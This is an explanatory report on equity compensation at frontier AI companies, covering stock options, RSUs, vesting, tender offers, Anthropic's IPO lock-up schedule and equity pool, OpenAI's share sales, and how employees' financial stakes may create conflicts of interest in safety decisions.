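# Equity Pay and Personal Financial Stakes Among Employees of Frontier AI Companies

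## How AI companies pay their staff in shares

Equity pay gives employees shares in their employer, or a right to acquire them, on top of a cash salary. Technology start-ups have paid people this way for decades. Frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Equity pay is especially important at these companies because some have grown in value so fast that their shares have made thousands of employees rich. Many of the same employees test models for dangerous behaviour, help decide when to release them, and speak in public about the risks. They have a financial stake in the outcome, meaning that they gain or lose money when the company's value changes.

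People disagree about whether such stakes affect employees' judgement, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what the employees own. Someone with "a million dollars in equity" may be able to sell it immediately, or may lose all of it if they resign.

### Options, stock units and profit units

A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a set price, called the exercise price, which the company chooses on the day of the grant. Suppose an employee receives 100 options with an exercise price of $10. If the share price rises to $50, she can pay $1,000 for shares worth $5,000, a gain of $4,000. If it falls to $8, she leaves the options unused and loses nothing. In general, N options with exercise price K are worth N × max(S − K, 0) to someone who can use them when the share price is S.

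A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is a promise to deliver a share once the employee has met certain conditions, usually continued employment. The employee pays nothing for the share. A hundred RSUs are worth $5,000 at a share price of $50 and $800 at $8, a price at which the options would be worthless.

OpenAI used to give employees "profit participation units" instead of RSUs and options, according to Sherwood News. These units were claims on a subsidiary's profits, which investors also held. For a time, OpenAI capped the growth of a unit at ten times its original value. An employee might receive 100 units worth $20 each. If a buyer later pays $60 a unit, she gets $6,000. If the units would otherwise have risen to $300 each, the cap limits them to $200, so she gets $20,000 instead of $30,000. If the subsidiary never makes a profit and no buyer appears, she gets nothing.

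OpenAI converted its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that this ended the profit caps, leaving employees with regular equity that grows in proportion to the company. Anthropic employees may hold options, RSUs, shares or a mixture, according to *Planning for What's Next at Anthropic*, a brochure for them from the wealth adviser Aspiriant. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that US companies make before selling shares to the public, also describes a special Class E stock for employees other than the founders. This stock is not a form of pay, because it lets them vote on a few matters but has no economic rights.

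### One grant from offer letter to cash

A hypothetical engineer, Mara, joins an AI start-up that has not yet listed on a stock exchange. The company offers her 4,800 options with an exercise price of $50, the value of a share that day. The options give her the right to buy $240,000 of shares for $240,000, so their value depends entirely on whether the share price rises. A recruiter might nevertheless describe them as $240,000 of equity.

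Mara's options vest over time, meaning that she gains the right to keep them in stages. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) treats her schedule as the start-up standard: four years, with a one-year "cliff". Nothing vests for the first twelve months. Then a quarter of the grant, 1,200 options, vests at once, and another 100 vest each month after that. If she resigns or the company dismisses her in month eleven, she leaves with no options.

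After the cliff, she can generally keep the options that have vested, although some AI company contracts have put even vested equity at risk. She has to stay to earn the remaining 3,600. Many companies give departing staff about three months to exercise vested options before they lapse, so a person who cannot raise the exercise price in that time loses options she has already earned.

At the end of year two the share is worth $150, and Mara exercises her first 1,200 options, paying the company $60,000. For ordinary options, US law treats the $100 difference between the price she paid for each share and its value as income, so she has $120,000 of taxable income but no cash from it. At a tax rate of 40% she owes $48,000. She has now put $108,000 of her own money into shares worth $180,000 on paper, with no market to sell them in. Before she exercised, she would have lost only a hoped-for gain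 if the company collapsed, but now she would lose her savings too. Tax-favoured options avoid that income tax at exercise but can trigger a separate levy, the alternative minimum tax, which Aspiriant tells Anthropic staff to plan for.

Employees pay nothing for RSUs, but the shares are taxed as wages when they arrive. Private companies therefore often add a second condition, such as a stock market listing, so that no tax is due before employees can sell. The longer a company puts off listing, the more these awards become a tax and cash-flow problem for their holders, as the Chinese financial outlet 金融界 notes in *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a report on OpenAI's share sales.

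Six months later, Mara's employer holds a tender offer, an organised sale in which staff of a private company can sell shares to investors or to the company. The price is $200 a share, and she may sell 400 of her 1,200 shares. She receives $80,000, which does not yet cover what she paid in.

The company did not have to offer Mara this sale. It decides whether to hold a tender, who may take part and how much each person may sell. OpenAI's October 2025 tender was open only to staff who had held their shares for two years, and nobody could sell more than $30 million, according to *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet 36氪. In August 2026 OpenAI used its own money to buy shares from current and former employees, whereas earlier sales had brought in investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank. 金融界 describes company-run sales of this sort as the main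 way to get cash before a listing, and separate private deals as a lesser one. Mara's remaining 800 shares could lose value before the next tender, or there may not be another.

At the end of year three, the company lists at $250 a share, which makes her 800 shares worth $200,000. She also holds 2,400 vested options with a paper gain of $480,000. She cannot sell any of it because she is under a lock-up, a period after a listing when insiders may not sell some or all of their shares. US securities law also limits sales. The law firm Cooley notes in a template prospectus that shares from options and RSUs are "restricted securities", which holders may sell to the public only if the company has registered them or an exemption applies.

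Mara cannot sell her 800 shares during the six-month lock-up. By the time it ends, the share price has dropped to $175, and her shares are worth $60,000 less than they were at the listing.

Real lock-ups are often looser than hers. Anthropic's opens in stages. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to Dina's *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026). MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts that first release at up to 315 million shares, held by current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders. Four more releases of 303 to 353 million shares each were due between 15 December and 2 February, and others were to follow over the next year, roughly every two weeks after each earnings report.

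Even a few days' wait to sell can change what employees' shares are worth. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, the first public trade came at $111.50, and three trading days later the price closed at $81.91, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). An employee could have sold her first 10% at the opening price, but the other 90% had lost more than a quarter of their opening value before the next release. Pau, in *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*, describes a fall over a longer period at Cerebras, an AI chip maker. Its shares dropped sharply in the six months after its listing, and employees who held on lost money.

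When the lock-up ends, Mara must still wait for a trading window, a period when company policy lets staff trade. She then sells the 800 shares for $140,000. Three and a half years after the offer letter, she has spent $108,000 and received $220,000 in cash, and she still owes some tax on the later gains. She also has 3,600 options left, 600 of them unvested, with a paper gain of $450,000, so most of her stake still depends on the share price.

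### Why companies do this

The textbook reason for paying staff in shares is that a young company is short of cash and can issue shares without spending any. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single funding round in March 2026, but according to 金融界, it and Anthropic each expect to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. Paying wages in shares leaves more cash for that. The existing owners bear the cost through dilution. If a company with 1,000 shares gives its staff 50 new ones, an investor with 100 shares goes from owning 10% of it to owning about 9.5%. CTech's *OpenAI is paying $1.5 million per employee in equity* lists substantial dilution and a growing operating loss among the effects of OpenAI's awards.

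Competition for staff is probably the stronger reason now. CTech links the size of the awards to industry-wide competition for researchers, which intensified in the summer of 2025 when Meta offered some recruits packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Equity helps a company hire, and vesting gives people a reason to stay, since they forfeit any unvested equity if they leave. Employees have less reason to stay once they have sold enough of their shares, so founders have traditionally resisted large staff sales before a listing. 36氪 argues that OpenAI broke with this custom because employees with years of paper wealth and no cash would otherwise have gone to rivals. Investors were also eager to buy the shares.

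Companies also grant shares so that staff will think like owners. Managers cannot watch every decision an engineer makes, but an engineer who holds shares has a personal reason to make decisions that raise the company's value. This motive bears more directly on safety than the others, because a company can hardly assume that equity will influence how hard people work without also influencing their other judgements.

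Competition for recruits has led OpenAI to loosen its vesting terms. In April 2025 the company cut its vesting cliff from the usual twelve months to six, and in December it told staff that it was dropping the cliff altogether, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). xAI had made a similar change that summer. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told employees that the aim was to encourage new hires to take risks. Walker, who heads research at Carta, which keeps share records for start-ups, thinks OpenAI would rather see someone leave after six months with a considerable sum than fail to hire that person at all. Walker doubts that most start-ups will copy the move.

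Options still vest over time under OpenAI's new rule. Assuming even monthly vesting, someone with Mara's grant who left after three months would keep 300 options, where the old rule gave her none, and forfeit the other 4,500. The change therefore removes the fear of losing everything by falling out with a manager in the first months, but barely affects the larger sum that depends on staying.

### Shares in a large group

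Employees of Google DeepMind or Meta avoid most of what Mara goes through because their employer's shares already trade on an exchange. When their RSUs vest, they can look up the share price and, within the trading windows, sell the same day. They don't have to wait for a tender offer, a listing or the end of a lock-up.

When an AI unit belongs to a larger group, the value of its employees' shares in the group depends less on how well AI does. If the unit makes up a fraction w of the group's value, and the unit's own value changes by a proportion g, the group's share price changes by about w × g, other things equal. For example, if w is 10%, an employee with $400,000 of shares in the group gains $40,000 if the AI unit doubles in value and loses $40,000 if it becomes worthless. At a start-up that only does AI, the same $400,000 of shares would rise to $800,000 or fall to zero. The calculation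 for a larger group also applies at xAI, which has been part of the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026.

However, nobody outside these groups can estimate w precisely, because AI is now also part of advertising, search and cloud computing. Groups also own stakes in their rivals. Dina puts Google's stake in Anthropic at about 14% and Amazon's at nearly 15%, so a researcher at Google DeepMind has a small interest in a competitor's share price. Even when w is low, an employee's stake in the AI unit can be large. If w is 10%, a $100 million package at Meta exposes its owner to the AI unit as much as $10 million of shares in a pure AI start-up would.

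### What a stake might change

All these employees have a conflict of interest as lawyers and ethicists use the term, which is a private interest that could sway a judgement owed to others, whether or not it does. Say Mara must decide if a worrying test result justifies delaying a release, and the delay would knock 10% off a $175 share. She would lose $63,000 on her 3,600 remaining options, and she has the conflict even if she decides perfectly. Anthropic built its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the board, around the same idea. The company states on the cover of its filing that the trustees are meant to be "financially disinterested", which employees who hold its shares cannot be.

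The conflict can do harm through motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one would like to be true, often without noticing. Mara might look harder for flaws in the alarming test than in the reassuring one and come away sincerely convinced that the model is safe. Asking employees whether their shares influence them will not settle whether a stake changes what people believe, because someone who reasons this way feels only that she has looked at the evidence.

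A stake might change what people do even if it doesn't change what they believe. Mara could conclude that the model is dangerous and say nothing, because she has unvested options or because a public warning would hurt the share price. But an employee who has already sold enough shares to live on may find it easier to object or quit.

Employees with more equity may also worry less because of selection, a difference between groups that comes from who joins, stays or leaves. Researchers who think the work is reckless may turn down the job, or leave early and forfeit their unvested equity, while optimists stay and collect theirs. A survey would then find that the people with the most shares worry least, even though no one had changed their mind. An experiment that assigns stakes at random can test whether having a stake changes beliefs, but it cannot detect selection, because random assignment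 removes it.

Employees' confidence in their company can also affect how large a stake they keep. When Anthropic let staff sell shares in early 2026, they sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly been willing to buy. One possible reason, relayed by 金融界, is that some expected a better price after the listing. Employees who are confident in the company keep their shares and have more at stake as a result, which would produce the same link between wealth and optimism, but with optimism as the cause.

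## What filings and share sales show about the size of the stakes

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and its final prospectus probably contains the fullest public count of staff equity at any frontier AI company. OpenAI is private and publishes no such count, so the best evidence comes from tender offers, which show how much staff sold but not how much they kept. SpaceX, Meta and Google report stock pay for their whole workforces, of which AI researchers are a small part.

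### Anthropic's options and stock units

Investors in the offering paid $83 a share. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that they had bought 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion. Nearly all of these were new shares. According to Novaknown, the seven co-founders sold the other 23.6 million and each received about $280 million. Other staff could sell only once public trading began.

Employees held options and RSUs in addition to any shares they already owned. The counts below come from the final prospectus, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). The options had an average exercise price of $2.91.

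| | Shares | Value of each at the offer price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 1,774,342,693 | $83 − $2.91 = $80.09 | $142.1 billion |
| RSUs | 1,026,660,010 | $83 | $85.2 billion |
| Both | 2,801,002,703 | | $227.3 billion |

EconoTimes gets $232.5 billion because it does not subtract the $5.2 billion employees would have to pay to exercise their options. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so the average is $43.9 million per employee before subtracting the exercise cost and $42.9 million after.

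The exercise cost matters little because $2.91 is only 3.5% of the offer price. Most of these options must have been granted when the shares were worth a few dollars. Mara's options, with their $50 exercise price, would become worthless if her $175 share lost three quarters of its value, but Anthropic's average option would still be worth something after a 96% fall, so in practice it behaves like a share.

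Very few employees could collect $42.9 million. None of the $85.2 billion in RSUs had met their service condition by the day of the listing, so employees still had to earn all of it by staying. Those RSUs account for about $16 million of the average. Some of the options were probably unvested too. At the 40% tax rate that Mara paid, $42.9 million would be about $26 million after tax, although the true rate depends on the kind of option and where the employee lives.

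The average may also overstate what a current employee has. The total may include awards held by former employees, who can hold vested options, but the 5,300 includes only current staff.

On the other hand, the total leaves out shares that staff already owned, for example from exercising options earlier. Their number can be roughly estimated from the first-day release of up to 315 million shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that the cap was 10% of everything that staff, former staff and other non-founder insiders held under lock-up. If 315 million is 10%, the group held about 3.15 billion shares and awards, about 350 million more than the options and RSUs alone. Those extra shares would be worth $29 billion at the offer price. This estimate assumes that all options and RSUs count towards the cap. If unvested awards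 do not count, staff and former staff own considerably more shares outright.

An average is also a poor guide to a typical employee's stake when holdings are very unequal. If a tenth of the staff held 70% of the $227.3 billion, the other nine tenths would average about $14 million each. The prospectus gives only totals, so outsiders cannot work out the real split from it. But Bercea's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024. More than four fifths of the present staff therefore joined after that, and they probably hold much less each than earlier employees.

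### The founders' part

The founders' awards make little difference to the average. Each of the seven has 2,185,400 options and 639,500 RSUs that vest within 60 days, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A company's count of outstanding awards normally covers everyone who holds them, so these are probably in the total, though the press accounts do not confirm this. The seven founders' awards come to about 19.8 million shares, or 0.7% of the total, and excluding them would lower the average by about $300,000. The founders may also hold awards that vest later, but those figures are not public.

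Nearly all of the founders' wealth is in shares they own outright, which the sum above does not include. Each founder still had about 237 million shares after the sale, worth $19.7 billion at the offer price. That is more than 450 times the value of the average employee's options and RSUs, so it is hard to tell what an ordinary researcher has at stake from figures that combine founders and staff as "Anthropic insiders". All seven founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth.

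The ownership table that names the founders omits most senior staff. Benjamin Mann has worked at Anthropic since it began, and people often call him a co-founder, but the company does not count him as one in its filing. Lichtenberg points out that Mann's stake is therefore undisclosed. The stakes of almost all researchers who work on safety tests or release decisions are also undisclosed.

### How far the total moves

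Since the average option behaves like a share, the pool's value rises and falls almost in proportion to the share price. Each $1 change in the price moves it by $2.8 billion, or about $528,000 per employee. The table below repeats the calculation at five prices, with the same number of awards and the same 5,300 employees.

| Share price | When | Options and RSUs, after exercise cost | Average per employee |
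|---|---|---|---|
| $58.90 | Last private funding round, spring 2026 | $159.8 billion | $30.2 million |
| $83.00 | Offer price, 18 November | $227.3 billion | $42.9 million |
| $111.50 | First public trade, 19 November | $307.1 billion | $58.0 million |
| $88.30 | Close, 20 November | $242.2 billion | $45.7 million |
| $81.91 | Close, 24 November | $224.3 billion | $42.3 million |

Over the four trading days from the first public trade to the close on 24 November, the pool lost about $83 billion, or $15.6 million per employee. The $58.90 row is the least reliable, because investors in that round bought preferred stock, which carries rights that ordinary shares lack. An ordinary share was probably worth somewhat less at the time.

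There is reason to expect more large swings in the share price. At the 24 November price, investors valued Anthropic at roughly 40 times its sales over the past year, Novaknown reports, and the company had made an operating loss of $567 million in its latest quarter. Such a price depends mostly on expected growth, so news about that growth can change it a lot. If a safety delay cut an $83 share price by 10%, as in Mara's case, the average employee would lose about $4.4 million on paper.

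The table also assumes that employees could sell at the quoted price, but they could not all do so at once. Their 2.8 billion options and RSUs cover about two and a half times as many shares as the whole offering, so selling them together would push the price down. The investor Michael Kramer, cited in MarketWatch, also expects the stock to drift lower if insiders sell as their lock-ups expire.

### Why reports disagree about what Anthropic is worth

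Reports of the listing put Anthropic's value at either about $1.1 trillion or about $1.5 trillion. Both figures use the $83 share price but count different shares. By Bercea's reading of the prospectus, the company would have 13.22 billion shares outstanding after the offering, which at $83 each are worth about $1.10 trillion. The larger figure uses a "fully diluted" count of about 18.14 billion, which adds shares that the company has promised but not yet issued.

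MarketWatch counts 13.4 billion shares outstanding, including 147 million extra shares that the underwriting banks had an option to buy. Lichtenberg estimates 16.9 billion fully diluted shares, based on share numbers from the end of June, before the company issued new stock in the offering.

The fully diluted share count is the better one for studying staff pay. It is 4.9 billion shares larger than the count of outstanding shares. Options and RSUs make up 2.8 billion of that difference, or about 15% of the fully diluted total. A valuation that uses only outstanding shares leaves out most of the equity that employees have been promised.

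Mixing the two counts can also hide how much employees gained. Anthropic's share price rose 41%, from $58.90 in its spring funding round to $83, but comparing the round's $965 billion valuation with $1.10 trillion gives an increase of only 14%. At $58.90 a share, $965 billion works out at about 16.4 billion shares, so it must include many that the company had not yet issued.

### When Anthropic staff can sell

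Anthropic's lock-up limits share sales for up to 180 days for most staff and investors, and for up to 365 days for the founders and certain holders of more than 0.5% of the company. Bercea gives the largest number of shares that each stage can release.

| Earliest date | Shares released, at most | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million | $26 billion |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million | $25 billion |
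| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | $25 billion |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million | $29 billion |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million | $29 billion |
| After the results for 2026 | 1.7 billion | $141 billion |
| After the results for early 2027, or 17 May at the latest | 3.0 billion | $249 billion |

There are smaller releases between the last two rows and more after them. Most of the founders' shares are released last, by 18 November 2027.

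Only the 19 November release consists entirely of shares held by staff and other non-founder insiders. The four dated releases that follow may include few staff shares or none. Bercea says they come from both lock-up groups, but Novaknown describes the December release as 1.8% of larger holders' shares and says the next release for employees is a further 35% after the annual results. If Novaknown is right, ordinary employees cannot sell more than the first 10% until early 2027.

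The 315 million shares in the first release were worth about $26 billion at the offer price and $35 billion at the first public trade. It is not known how many of them employees sold. Investors traded 857 million shares that day, so eligible insiders would have supplied under 40% of the volume even if they had sold every share they were allowed to. Anthropic's eight officers and directors must report their trades, and by 26 November none had reported a sale on the market. One director, Chris Liddell, had bought 60,240 shares at the offer price. Ordinary employees do not have to report their trades, so when a researcher talks in public about AI risk, her audience cannot tell whether she has sold a tenth of her stake or none of it.

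### OpenAI's share sales

OpenAI's tender offers have grown with its valuation. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, bought staff shares in late 2024, when each person could sell up to $10 million. In August 2025, *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reported plans for a larger sale to SoftBank and the investment firms Thrive Capital and Dragoneer. By October that sale had reached about $6.6 billion, and OpenAI had raised the limit to $30 million a person.

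More than 600 current and former employees took part in the October sale, and about 75 of them reached the limit, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Employees Sell $6.6 Billion in Shares in Pre-IPO Tender*. The average seller received about $11 million. The 75 at the limit together received about $2.25 billion, so about an eighth of the sellers took a third of the money. The others averaged about $8 million.

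Those sums are cash, before tax, which makes them firmer than any of the paper values for Anthropic. But they are a minimum for what the sellers owned. Someone who sold $30 million of shares may have had $31 million or $300 million. Because of the two-year holding rule, the sale also gives no information about recent recruits. And the whole $6.6 billion was only about 1.3% of the company at the $500 billion valuation in reports from the time. (Particle.news gives $400 billion, which does not match them.)

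OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of staff shares in August 2026. Calcalistech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*, citing a Bloomberg report, puts the valuation at $852 billion. That is 70% above the October figure, but employees who had kept their shares did not gain 70%. Part of the increase was new money from the March funding round, which did not by itself make existing shares worth more because OpenAI issued new shares in return.

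CTech reported that OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 alone. Anthropic's $42.9 million is the value of all outstanding awards from several years, after a steep rise in the share price. Much of the nearly thirtyfold gap comes from this difference in what is measured, not from more generous pay at Anthropic. An OpenAI employee who received $1.5 million of equity every year for four years would have $6 million if the share price never changed.

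For people who joined early, the change in share price matters far more than the size of the grant. Particle.news reports that early OpenAI grants have risen more than a hundredfold in value. A grant worth $100,000 at the start would now be worth over $10 million, almost as much as the average seller received in October 2025.

Employees can also keep a stake in OpenAI after they leave. Fortune (2024) noted that three of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, seemed to qualify for the late-2024 sale as former OpenAI employees. Anthropic declined to comment on whether any of its staff took part. Someone who works at one AI company may therefore also gain financially from a competitor's success.

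### SpaceX, Meta and Google

SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026, four months after it absorbed xAI. Roughly 400 current and former SpaceX employees have stakes that have passed $100 million each, according to Fortune (2026). Together, those stakes must be worth over $40 billion. Fortune's figure does not separate people who build AI models from people who build rockets, so it is not a count of people whom AI has made rich. Most of the 400 probably come from the rocket and satellite business, because SpaceX is more than twenty years old and xAI was founded in 2023.

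The number of people above such a threshold also depends on the share price that day. SpaceX's shares opened 11% above their offer price but had fallen below it after 21 trading days, as Novaknown notes in comparing the listing with Anthropic's.

An xAI researcher with SpaceX shares has a financial interest in the success of a competitor, Anthropic, and so do Google DeepMind's researchers. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, a SpaceX subsidiary, up to $120.5 billion for computing capacity under contracts that run into 2029. Google also sells computing capacity to Anthropic and spent about $10 billion on additional Anthropic shares at the listing.

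For Meta and Google, the public evidence about AI researchers' pay consists mostly of press reports about individual offers, the largest of which Meta made in 2025. These reports cover a few sought-after people, so they don't show what a typical researcher at either company holds. They also tend to give totals for several years, so a $200 million package over four years, for example, is $50 million a year.

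Meta's share price also depends only partly on AI. If AI made up 10% of the company's value, a researcher would need $429 million of Meta shares to match the average Anthropic employee's financial stake in AI, or $143 million if AI made up 30%.

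## Who gains: differences by joining date, role and age

Two people doing the same job at the same AI company can hold stakes that differ tenfold because one joined earlier. Joining date probably accounts for more of the inequality among staff than role or seniority does. The effect of age is harder to assess because no frontier AI company publishes equity figures by age.

### Two equal grants, two years apart

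Ana and Ben are hypothetical engineers at the same start-up. Each receives RSUs worth $400,000 on the day they join. Ana joins when a share is worth $2, so she gets 200,000 units. Ben joins two years later, when a share is worth $20, and gets 20,000. A year after that, the company lists at $83 a share. Ana's grant is now worth $16.6 million and Ben's $1.66 million.

A grant worth V at a joining price of P is worth V × S / P when the share price reaches S. Ana and Ben have the same V and S, so their stakes always differ by a factor of ten, as their joining prices do.

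Options widen the gap because Ben would also pay a higher exercise price. The table assumes each of them could have received the same number of options instead of RSUs.

| Share price | Ana's RSUs | Ben's RSUs | Ana's options | Ben's options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $83 | $16.6 million | $1.66 million | $16.2 million | $1.26 million |
| $20 | $4 million | $400,000 | $3.6 million | $0 |

If their RSUs vest evenly over four years, Ana has earned three quarters of hers by the listing and Ben a quarter of his. If both resigned that day, she would keep $12.45 million and he would keep $415,000. Ana could live on that for the rest of her life, while Ben has a strong reason to stay until more of his RSUs vest.

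A company can make up some of the difference by offering later recruits larger grants, but Ben's would have to be worth $4 million to match Ana's. Ana also took a bigger risk, because the company was more likely to fail when she joined. Many people who accept shares in young start-ups never make any money from them.

Real grants have grown by similar multiples. The Executive Brief's *SpaceX’s 2022 $365,000 equity grant could top $4 million at IPO math* describes an analysis by the pay-comparison site Levels.fyi, in which a grant from August 2022 grew about elevenfold. Dilution and tax could reduce the actual gain.

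At Anthropic, many employees are closer to Ben's position than to Ana's. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been there for only about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). If he is right, about half the staff joined after early 2026. A $1 million grant priced at the spring funding round's $58.90 a share was worth $1.41 million at the offer price. That is a good return for a few months, but far smaller than the return for people who joined when shares cost a few dollars.

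### How many people have passed each threshold

Most reports of how many AI employees have become millionaires rely on one firm, Hill, founded by Andrew Benson. Its estimates for Anthropic, which use the $83 offer price, appear most fully in Firoz (2026), *Anthropic IPO leaves 5,100 employees as paper millionaires*. NCEO's *More than 4,000 SpaceX Employees Have over $1 Million in Stock* traces the SpaceX estimates to a post by Benson on X.

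| Value of stake | Anthropic, about 5,300 staff | SpaceX, about 22,000 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Over $1 million | about 5,100 | about 4,400 |
| Over $10 million | up to 2,800 | no estimate reported |
| Over $100 million | about 600 | about 400 |

CNN, Reuters, Newsweek and Fortune all carried Hill's Anthropic figures, but they were repeating one estimate, so their agreement does not make it more reliable. CNBC had a lower figure for the top group, reporting that at least 400 early hires would have $100 million or more, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*. Four days later Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, gave Hill's count for that group as 598 people excluding the founders, a more precise number than an outsider can know.

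Hill does not appear to have published its method, but a model of this kind usually has to work roughly as follows:

1. Estimate how many people joined in each period, from headcounts and online profiles.
2. Estimate a typical grant for each role and level, from job offers that people have shared.
3. Divide each grant by the share price when the person joined, to get a number of shares.
4. Adjust the results so that they add up to the total in the prospectus.
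5. Multiply by the current share price and count the people above each threshold.

The model's division of the total among employees is a guess, because it lacks data on who negotiated a larger grant or received more equity after a promotion. It also lacks data on who has already sold shares. Suppose Ana had sold half of her shares at an earlier tender offer. She might still be worth more than $10 million, but her stake in the company would be only $8.3 million at the offer price. The number of rich employees can therefore differ from the number with a lot to lose, and only the second bears directly on conflicts of interest.

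The thresholds are consistent with very different divisions of the equity. If Hill's counts are right and everyone's stake comes from the $227.3 billion in options and RSUs, the top 600 people must hold at least $60 billion, or 26% of the total. They could hold as much as $203 billion, or 89%, if everybody else were only just above the threshold for their group. In one plausible division, people with between $1 million and $10 million average $4 million, and those with between $10 million and $100 million average $30 million. The top 600 would then hold about two thirds of the total, or roughly $250 million each on average.

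The figure of 600 looks possible, since it is nearly two thirds of the roughly 940 people who worked at Anthropic at the end of 2024. The figure of 2,800 is harder to reconcile with Kedrosky's estimate. If half of the 5,300 employees joined in the past nine months, at least 150 of them would need to have passed $10 million, even if every longer-serving colleague had too. A recruit who joined at $58.90 would need a grant worth $7.1 million. Perhaps some received that much, and people who joined slightly earlier would have needed less. But Hill's estimate may also be too high or include former employees, or Kedrosky's estimate of tenure may be too short. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, gives the number as "up to 2,800", which is safer than treating it as a count.

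Hill also has a commercial interest in the subject. *Meet the team* describes Hill's mission as opening private markets to ordinary households, and stories about employees who got rich from private shares are good publicity for that. This is a reason to want to see the method behind the estimates, though it doesn't show that they are wrong. FutureSearch, which estimates the wealth of prominent people in AI, is more open about its uncertainty. It gives the robotics founder Brett Adcock a range of $16 billion to $26 billion, and it discounts Anthropic founders' shares because of the lock-up.

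Comparisons with the general population need similar care. Fore reports that Anthropic has more people worth $100 million than London, Paris or Los Angeles, using city counts from the wealth-migration firm Henley & Partners. But the Anthropic figure is before tax and may include equity employees have not yet earned. Fore also cites the financier Steve Rattner's calculation that Anthropic's staff and founders together had about $433 billion at the first day's closing price, more than the combined wealth of the poorest third of Americans. The seven founders' shares made up about $161 billion of that, or 37%.

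Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, attributes the founders' nearly equal stakes to a philosophy of internal pay parity. Jack Clark, who led the company's policy work, therefore has almost the same stake as Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. Stakes may differ much more between ordinary policy and science employees, but there is no public data comparing them.

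### Engineers and everyone else

Salaries give some idea of how Anthropic values different roles. The first four rows below come from copies of its job postings on the job board Zero G Talent. The last row comes from *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). "Staff" in that row's job title means a senior engineer.

| Role | Advertised annual pay |
|---|---|
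| IT support engineer | $170,000 to $230,000 |
| Account executive, sales to start-ups | $223,000 to $290,000 |
| Infrastructure tax lead (contract post) | $300,000 to $370,000 |
| Infrastructure engineer | $300,000 to $405,000 |
| Staff software engineer | $320,000 to $405,000 |

At the midpoint of each salary range, an infrastructure engineer earns about 1.8 times as much as an IT support engineer. Equity grants probably differ more than salaries, because companies compete hardest for technical staff. But joining date can easily outweigh role. An IT support engineer who joined when Ana did could have more at stake than a researcher who joined when Ben did and now tests models for dangerous behaviour.

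According to Firoz, Benson likewise told CNN that people who joined Anthropic in 2023 or 2024 could do significantly better than senior staff who arrived in 2026. Hill's estimates cover administrative staff as well as researchers and engineers.

The average stake across all employees is not a reliable guide to a researcher's stake. In August 2026 Anthropic was advertising more than 500 jobs. About 90 were in sales, just over 60 in AI research and engineering, and 47 in security, according to Fore. Many of the company's shareholders have no direct part in deciding whether a model is safe to release, but they also gain if it sells well.

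The contrast is sharper between AI engineers and people at ordinary start-ups. Walker found that the average package for someone who joined a start-up in 2025 was 50% smaller than in 2022. That drop is measured in shares, so lower valuations alone don't explain it. Meanwhile, pay for AI and machine-learning engineers had risen by more than 30% in twelve months. These figures cover different periods, so they can't be combined into a single ratio. OpenAI's shares are also much easier to sell than those of a typical start-up, as Walker notes, so a dollar of equity there is worth more to its holder.

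OpenAI's average stock award in 2025 was $1.5 million, about six times the inflation-adjusted average at Google around the time it went public, according to Fortune (2026). Google's average had been the highest of any earlier large start-up.

### People who work for suppliers

All these averages leave out non-employees who work on a company's products or in its offices. Futurism's *Well Stocked* points out that OpenAI hires cleaners and security officers through outside suppliers, so they probably receive no OpenAI shares and do not count towards the $1.5 million average. If OpenAI had 1,000 such workers alongside its 4,000 employees, including them would cut the average to $1.2 million.

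At SpaceX, how much workers gained from equity depended heavily on who employed them. Juan Hernandez, a welder who once earned $28 an hour, had shares worth about $880,000 at the offer price because he worked for SpaceX itself, according to The Daily Signal's *Millionaires and Billionaires Are Blooming Like Red Roses* (2026). A welder who did the same work for a subcontractor would normally have received only wages. Gavin Petit, a launch engineer who joined SpaceX in 2012 on $80,000 a year, had 50,000 shares worth $5.4 million by the summer.

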